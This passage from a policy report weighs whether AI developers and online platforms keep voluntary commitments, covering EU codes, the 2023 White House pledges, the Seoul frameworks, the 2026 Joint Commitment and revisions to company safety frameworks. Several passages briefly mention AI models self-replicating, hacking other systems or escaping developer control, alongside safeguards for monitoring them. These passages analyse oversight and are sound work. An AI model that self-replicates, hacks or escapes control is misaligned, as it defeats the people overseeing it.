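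Some of the reasons platforms gave for rejecting fact-checking commitments were hard to believe. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, said fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks, but in its own risk assessment it rated election misinformation as a high risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". TikTok kept some of the measures on the condition that similar services did the same.

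The cuts fit the prediction in the first section that companies will promise less when someone starts enforcing their promises. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason. American politics is another possible explanation, because Donald Trump was returning to office and Mark Zuckerberg had just announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. But Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact checking commitments* reported that the same companies asked that month for the hate speech code to come under the DSA. They had already met that code's main numerical target for years.

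Google changed its practices as well as its commitments. In June 2025, five months after withdrawing from the fact-checking measures, it announced that it would end the fact-check summaries in its search results, according to EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025). *Accountability in name only* (2026) lists giving policymakers outside evidence about the code among fact-checkers' functions, so having fewer fact-checkers would also mean less of that evidence.

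### The first results since the change

The Commission held no official hate speech tests in 2023 or 2024. It was renegotiating the code at the time, and one participant told Michalon that the Commission did not want to put "extra pressure" on the companies. The first round under the revised code ran from November to mid-December 2025, with 3,356 reports from 41 organisations (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's assessment of Meta's compliance with code of conduct* (2026)). The target was still to review 50% of reports within 24 hours, far below the 90% that companies had averaged in 2020.

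The platforms kept their commitment to review most reports in time, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). INACH, the network that coordinated the groups, published figures for more than 2,000 of the cases, and its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) is less favorable to the platforms.

| Platform | Assessed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary user's report |
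|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% |

YouTube's 20% isn't conclusive evidence of a breach, because INACH could count only responses that its members saw. YouTube sent none for 74% of the reports, but it may have reviewed some of those without telling anyone. The Commission also noted that every platform except X disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong channel. The target doesn't cover removals, and Instagram, the fastest platform to respond, removed fewer than two in five posts.

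The results can't be compared with those of earlier official rounds because the method changed. But INACH, which has no reason to flatter the platforms, found them "considerably better" than in its own 2024 exercise. The improvement may be smaller than it seems, because X and YouTube sometimes hid a post in one country but left it visible elsewhere.

Audits have added little so far. Five of the seven large platforms in the hate speech code had it covered in their 2025 audit reports, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, published in Compact by the audit firm KPMG. TikTok had not yet included it, and X did not report on individual commitments. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. X replaced its first auditor after a fairly critical report, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

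The 2025–26 audits are the first to cover the disinformation code. Companies were still publishing reports from that cycle on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir warned in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that such documents don't establish whether users are safe.

The Commission has based its penalties on the DSA's own rules. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, and later fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. It also obtained a commitment from Meta to make illegal posts easier to report on Facebook and Instagram. The subject is close to that of the hate speech code, but this commitment is binding under the DSA, so the Commission can enforce it.

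## Have AI developers kept the promises they made to governments?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody arranged any tests of compliance when the first seven signed, whereas the platforms that signed Europe's hate speech code knew that outside groups would test them.

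*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's short text of the commitments, describes them as "only a first step" towards binding rules. The companies intended to keep them until rules on the same issues came into force. Commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model about as good as GPT-4 without having promised to test it. For the September group, the White House changed the benchmark to each company's own most advanced model.

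Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and relied only on what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
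|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
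| Public reporting | Publish what major new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and safety, and protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

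These figures come from the version of the paper with the full score tables. Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives an average of 52%. The figure for model weight security is also inconsistent, at 17% in both abstracts but 22.9% in the results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which scores 0% for that commitment in the text and 100% in the tables. This doesn't affect the ranking of the leading companies.

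### From a promise to a score

The third commitment includes establishing "a robust insider threat detection program", a system for spotting employees who might steal or leak a model's weights. Wang and colleagues turned this phrase into one indicator. They collected each company's relevant documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them separately scored every company, citing a source and quotation for each decision, and all four authors discussed any disagreement.

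Anthropic earned the point because its safety policy refers to an insider risk programme. Amazon did not, because the researchers found nothing about insiders that was specific to Nova, its flagship model. They found nothing relevant from Adobe, and even OpenAI did not earn the point. Each point is worth a third of a company's score for weight security and 3.3 percentage points of its total.

Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and very probably watches for employees who steal from it. Anthropic earned the point with a statement in its policy, and no outsider checked how well its programme works. The indicator therefore measures whether a company has publicly said it does something, which is only loosely related to whether it does.

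The researchers applied the same rule to all 30 indicators, recording no compliance where they found no disclosure. The 17% figure for weight security therefore means that companies publicly demonstrated 8 of the 48 available points, and they may have met the criteria for any number of the other 40 without disclosing it. Secrecy is easier to excuse here than elsewhere, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers. But at least one company satisfied each of the three weight security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed a little more without much risk.

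Public reporting is the exception, because companies had promised to publish, and any company that published nothing about a model the commitment covered broke that promise. All 16 companies described what their flagship model could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a model's abilities and much less reason to publish its failures. Some of the other 11 may not have had a model powerful enough to be covered, but the gap is still the study's best evidence of broken promises.

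Some scores are too generous. The 92% for provenance includes companies that got full marks automatically because they make no audio or image models. Without those points, the overall average would be about 50%. All 16 companies also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although the researchers found no evidence that members shared sensitive information there. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company did something that worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

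The vague wording of the commitments made compliance harder to judge. Companies promised to work on "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", but the text does not define how much work would be enough. Even with a written rubric, the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, or about a quarter. With wording this vague, a company can hardly know whether it has complied, and it can easily claim that it has.

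### Would they have done it anyway?

Wang and colleagues measured adherence as far as companies' disclosures allowed. They had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that had not signed, so their study can't show whether the commitments had any effect. The effect of some commitments was probably small. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing.

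The scores also suggest that companies committed to what they were already doing. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is plausible because the White House negotiated the text with those companies first.

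Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, predicts scores even better. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself earned companies up to two points for information sharing, but that explains at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups. The members are also large companies that build frontier models and publish long reports about them. Palantir and Salesforce mostly sell software built on models, so a promise to guard model weights may have had little to do with their work.

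### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. By February 2025, the number of signatories had risen to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. This promise was much easier to check than a promise to advance privacy, because the public can see whether a framework exists.

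*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in December 2025 that 12 of the 20 developers had published a frontier safety policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The other two are less clear-cut, because IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. A later count would be weaker evidence about voluntary promises, because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

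Twelve out of 20 signatories is a poor result for a promise that a company can keep by posting a document on its website. But those 12 include most of the best-known American developers, so their frameworks cover more than 60% of frontier AI. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had published a framework.

There is also some evidence that this pledge changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so the pledge required nothing new of them. The other nine published theirs afterwards. Some may have been planning to do so anyway, and by then they could also see regulation coming in Europe. But the pledge probably got at least a few frameworks written, because it came with a specific task, a deadline and a public list of who had finished, all of which the White House commitments lacked. The count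 includes every published framework, whether strict or empty.

### Disputed cases

Within a year, critics began accusing companies of breaking their promises. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher of AI companies' safety efforts, pointed out that OpenAI's reward scheme for outsiders who find flaws excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the 2023 text names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

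Meta's answer is scientifically reasonable, since a model that can't break into a computer will struggle to spread to one. But the promise lists self-replication separately from hacking, which weakens Meta's defence. Stein-Perlman also conceded that most companies were technically meeting most commitments. The promise on rewards was so vague that a reward scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment, either because its scheme had changed by the end of 2024 or because they read the promise more generously.

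There have been similar arguments over how long companies spend on testing. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a week in 2024. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. OpenAI said the launch was stressful but that it had not cut corners. The commitments set no minimum length for red-teaming, so a week of rushed testing could satisfy them.

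Reports that appear after a model's release are harder to judge. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without such a report, saying it was not a frontier model.

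OpenAI's reply fits the limited scope of the White House commitments. Google's reply is less convincing, because an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one if the same people can use it. But the White House text requires a report for each significant release without a deadline, so a late report does not clearly break it. The delay still defeats much of the report's purpose, since customers and outside researchers used the model for three weeks without safety results.

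Companies and researchers also disagree about what a promise means. Meta considered its information-sharing commitment met because it had published material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but never specified that its reward scheme covered its AI systems. Anthropic lists each of its commitments on a web page, next to what it has done about it. This makes its claims easier to check, though the company chooses what to include.

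### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 requested up to 30 days of voluntary review before AI models are released. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The government can learn far more from an unreleased model than Wang and colleagues could from company websites, which partly solves the problem of verification, but only for officials. The details are in a voluntary framework that the administration completed in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and was still keeping secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework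 covered or who had access to it.

A secret framework may be precise to the companies that have read it, but nobody else can judge whether they follow it. Conner's title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, although the order forbids mandatory licensing. If that is right, developers may cooperate because, like drug makers who follow guidance, they don't want to antagonise a government whose goodwill they need. Participation would then be high, but it would be weak evidence that the companies agreed with the policy.

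### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their executives met Donald Trump. Trump also published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators will assess the companies, and an independent board-level committee will review internal reports on the controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the administration announced no means of enforcement. At the time, OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit over a hack of Hugging Face,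 a site where developers share AI models. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hack.

This text is better targeted than the 2023 commitments. Five of the six signatories develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips but has also published a framework for its models. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign this one. The promises are also more concrete, since a company either has a board committee or does not. But they concern how a company organises itself more than how safe its models are. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same weakness. An AI company could set up a committee and hire an evaluator without changing when it releases a model.

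Outside evaluation is the biggest improvement over 2023. Its effect will depend on how much access evaluators get, who chooses them and whether they are allowed to publish their findings.

Citing the news site Semafor, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force expects companies to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and the review committees are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

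The companies will probably meet the first deadline, at least formally. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had internal safety teams years before they promised to create them, and METR and others were already evaluating some of their models. The companies could therefore keep most of their promises even if the promises had very little effect. The 33/50 Program had the same problem because it counted reductions from before it began. A useful progress report would separate what each company set up after 29 September from what it already had.

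Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". Duball observes that when Trump was asked who would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, the agency that could treat a broken public promise as deception. Leaving out the FTC gives developers no more reason to expect penalties for breaking this agreement.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, at Buckingham Palace, a British charity published ten principles that grew out of a September meeting in Scotland between King Charles and AI leaders. They require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). AI should also serve the environment and help create fulfilling work.

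These principles are at least as vague as the White House commitments. They apply to everyone involved in AI rather than to a particular kind of company, and they come with no announced way to check compliance. However, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out values against which people can judge their choices.

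It is unclear whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to "participants" from these and other companies who contributed to the principles. This is a weaker claim, because a company that helped to draft a text has not necessarily promised to follow it. One day after publication there was no follow-through to measure, and there may never be much because the wording is so general.

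The table compares the five texts against the three faults that Wang and colleagues identified.

| Pledge | Precise? | Suited to those it addresses? | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly not | No, nearly the same text for all 16 | Mostly not |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes on publishing a framework | Partly | Yes, whether a framework exists |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Partly, but the details are secret | Unclear which models it covers | No |
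| Joint Commitment, 2026 | More than in 2023 | Mostly | Uncertain |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No | No | No |

Developers have still kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework better than the others, so compliance has not steadily improved with newer pledges. The United States has moved towards checks by officials, evaluators and boards. These checks can go deeper than a count of published documents, but the public has to rely on what those insiders choose to reveal.

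### A first draft for law, or a substitute?

Defenders of pledges first point to their speed. The White House had its first seven signatures four months after the release of GPT-4. More than three years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Pledges avoid both obstacles, the first of which is the pacing problem and the second ordinary politics.

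A pledge can also be a first draft for law. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the commitments gave policymakers prototypes of possible policies. An Amazon executive called the commitments a foundation for work with governments around the world. Safety frameworks are the best example, because several companies had written one before any legislature required them to. Legislators could then see what a framework might contain, and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

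Pledges may last longer than binding rules. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody revoked the voluntary commitments. This is an advantage where governments change often, though companies can stop paying attention to a pledge that nobody monitors long before anyone formally withdraws it.

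Critics mainly complain that pledges look like oversight without providing it. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR accepted voluntary testing as a start but expected the world to eventually need "external assessments with teeth". After the Joint Commitment, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

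The argument that voluntary commitments are first drafts of law was stronger in 2023 than it is for the Joint Commitment, because a draft becomes law only if a government wants to legislate. The Biden White House wrote into the 2023 commitments that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". Although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Joint Commitment "a start", Duball described it in 2026 as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. Londono (2026) reviews the agreement sympathetically for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling it "in many ways a positive step", but even he considers other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

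Keeping legislators away may not be the only reason companies sign pledges. LaCasse notes that by early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their own views on what AI regulation should look like. A company that expects to keep an expensive promise has a reason to want its competitors bound by it too.

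## How firm are the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves?

Most of the 12 safety frameworks that Seoul signatories had published by December 2025 share a basic design, which Anthropic calls an "if-then" commitment. The company names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It describes how it will test for that ability and which safeguards a model with that ability would require. It also promises to hold the model back until those safeguards are in place.

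This design lets a company commit before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. But a strict promise to stop is of little use if the company can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The worry is that AI that speeds up its own development could bring on every other danger faster than anyone can prepare. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

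Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

No single test can show whether this has happened. Anthropic weighs the evidence in a report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

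On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one the company's overall direction. The statement to investors has more legal weight than anything in the policy because it appeared in an amended prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

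The policy lists two sets of safeguards for this threshold. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings for outside review. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more, including making a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

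Anthropic promises to delay a model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. The policy does not require a delay in the more likely case, where several companies are developing comparable models at about the same time and some are careless.

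Even so, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The company's policy allows it to pause even when it doesn't have to, so the pause may have been voluntary. Withholding models from the public also does little about automated research, which happens inside the company.

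### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the research organisation SaferAI. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

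Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Every best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Defining acceptable risk and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
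| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Decision-making and oversight | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The frameworks scored highest on who decides whether to release a model and on what basis, where ten companies scored at least 50%. The median score was 6% on what to do about a model that escapes its developer's control, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

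These scores, like those for the White House commitments, depend on what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't measure whether the rules are good, so a company could earn credit for a precise threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

The benchmark also explains some of the low marks. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, whose practices developed over decades, and they call the standard aspirational. The 54% is a fairer comparison because at least one AI company has already written down each practice behind it. However, 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies other than the five leading developers. A company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold can promise a lot because it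 will probably never have to follow through. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, covers one company and one risk. But METR saw extensive non-public data, so it could examine whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

### A promise its author can rewrite

A company can change its own safety framework whenever its leaders agree, while changing a contract requires the other party's agreement and changing a statute requires a legislature. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026. The table shows some of the changes that loosened it.

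| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger at this level |
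| 3.0, February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause | One company's pause could leave the field to less careful ones |

The first change followed a small breach. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between rounds. Better tests half as often may well be safer, but a company that meets a looser deadline hasn't necessarily become more careful.

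The February 2026 change altered the policy's central commitment. The 2023 version required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with the company's own plans, its recommendations for the industry and a few promises that depend on competitors.

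Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since a RAND report describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but preferred to admit the problem.

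An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Whether this was a breach depends on what Anthropic had promised. Every version of the policy was open to revision, and the company changed the rule before saying that any model had triggered it. Under the old policy, Anthropic also "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

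The timing supports the critics, because a promise to stop at a dangerous point is useful only if it is still in force when that point is reached. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research but that ruling this out was getting harder. Nine months later it announced that it had met the revised threshold. Anthropic therefore dropped its promise to pause shortly before keeping it might have hurt the company.

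### What OpenAI and Google wrote about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. The company promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that this "isn't much of a commitment" because the text requires so little assurance.

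In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

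The conditions make the clause more demanding than a bare exemption, and the public announcement would be easy to check. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival's dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little risk. The event that triggers the clause therefore also helps to satisfy this condition.

Google DeepMind went further, according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 3.0 of its framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release partly on the ground that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Google also replaced a numerical threshold for AI-driven research, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It stopped naming the internal councils that would review decisions and referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling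 and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

### Is one company's restraint pointless?

The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if four capable models have no safeguards, adding safeguards to a fifth achieves little. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead, because that company's restraint keeps the ability from everyone until a rival catches up. This is presumably why Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

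A single developer can reduce the risk of accidents inside its own systems without anyone else's help. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe this way. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one developer stops, the chance falls by about a fifth, to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%.

Anthropic replies that the least careful developers would then set the pace. In the example, the benefit of one developer stopping disappears if each of the other four becomes a quarter riskier. If the developer that stops was unusually careful, with a chance of only 0.5%, the others need to become only about an eighth riskier to cancel the benefit. But they might instead feel less pressure to rush with one fewer rival, which would increase the benefit. Nobody has good evidence on which is more likely. Anthropic wrote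 in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's own account of how it influences competitors also weakens the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice won them over, and recalls that those companies soon take an interest. Anthropic also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If competitors copy Anthropic's strict promises, they may also copy its decision to drop one.

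If developers accept this argument, any unilateral promise to stop is weak, because each developer can point to the others and drop its promise when competition makes it hard to keep. All five could carry on even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped. A developer that accepts the argument can still make less demanding promises. Anthropic, for example, introduced safeguards against AI help with biological weapons in May 2025 without waiting for other developers, at what it called reasonable cost.

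A joint promise could solve the problem if each company would rather stop than continue as long as the others stop too. The companies would then mainly need a common threshold and a way to check on one another. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is one side of such a bargain, but it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies. If some companies would rather continue while the others stop, checking isn't enough, and somebody also has to penalise the companies that continue.

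A binding rule can supply that penalty. It also keeps a company that stops from losing customers to domestic rivals, and the company can't revise the rule itself. Amodei now wants legislation to slow development, though he still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A national law can't bind developers in those states. It would also be slower to correct. Anthropic has clarified or revised its threshold for automated research twice since February 2026, and a legislature might have needed years to do the same.

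### Telling learning from weakening

One practical way to judge a change to a framework is to apply the old version to the company's next model. If both versions lead to the same decision, the change was probably a clarification. If the old version would have held the model back and the new one would allow its release, the company needs a much better reason for the change.

xAI fails this test. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final version without them. A draft is not a promise, but the sequence looks much more like weakening than learning. The final version also said xAI "may" notify law enforcement of a threat, where the draft had said it would do so immediately.

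Anthropic's July 2026 change to its research threshold looks more like learning. The company decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold by merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. This made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic published its reasoning and kept a measurable standard. Four months later it announced that it had met even the narrower version, which a company trying to avoid the threshold is unlikely to have done.

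Anthropic weakened its policy by ending the pause promise, although it explained the change at length, which lets outsiders judge it. Other parts of the policy became stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The current policy also says reviewers may publish anything except confidential information, which no framework promised when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

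Dated goals are easier to track than general commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and deadlines of past goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as outside bounty hunters did. The company reported success in October. Readers can see that it did not quietly lower the target, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

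Outsiders also need the evidence behind a decision. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether Anthropic applied its own threshold properly.

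## What changes when a voluntary code is tied to a statute?

A developer can loosen its own safety framework whenever it likes, and until recently no developer risked a fine for ignoring its framework. Legislators have since tied such promises to law in two ways. The EU's AI Act sets duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to publish their own frameworks.

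### How the European code works

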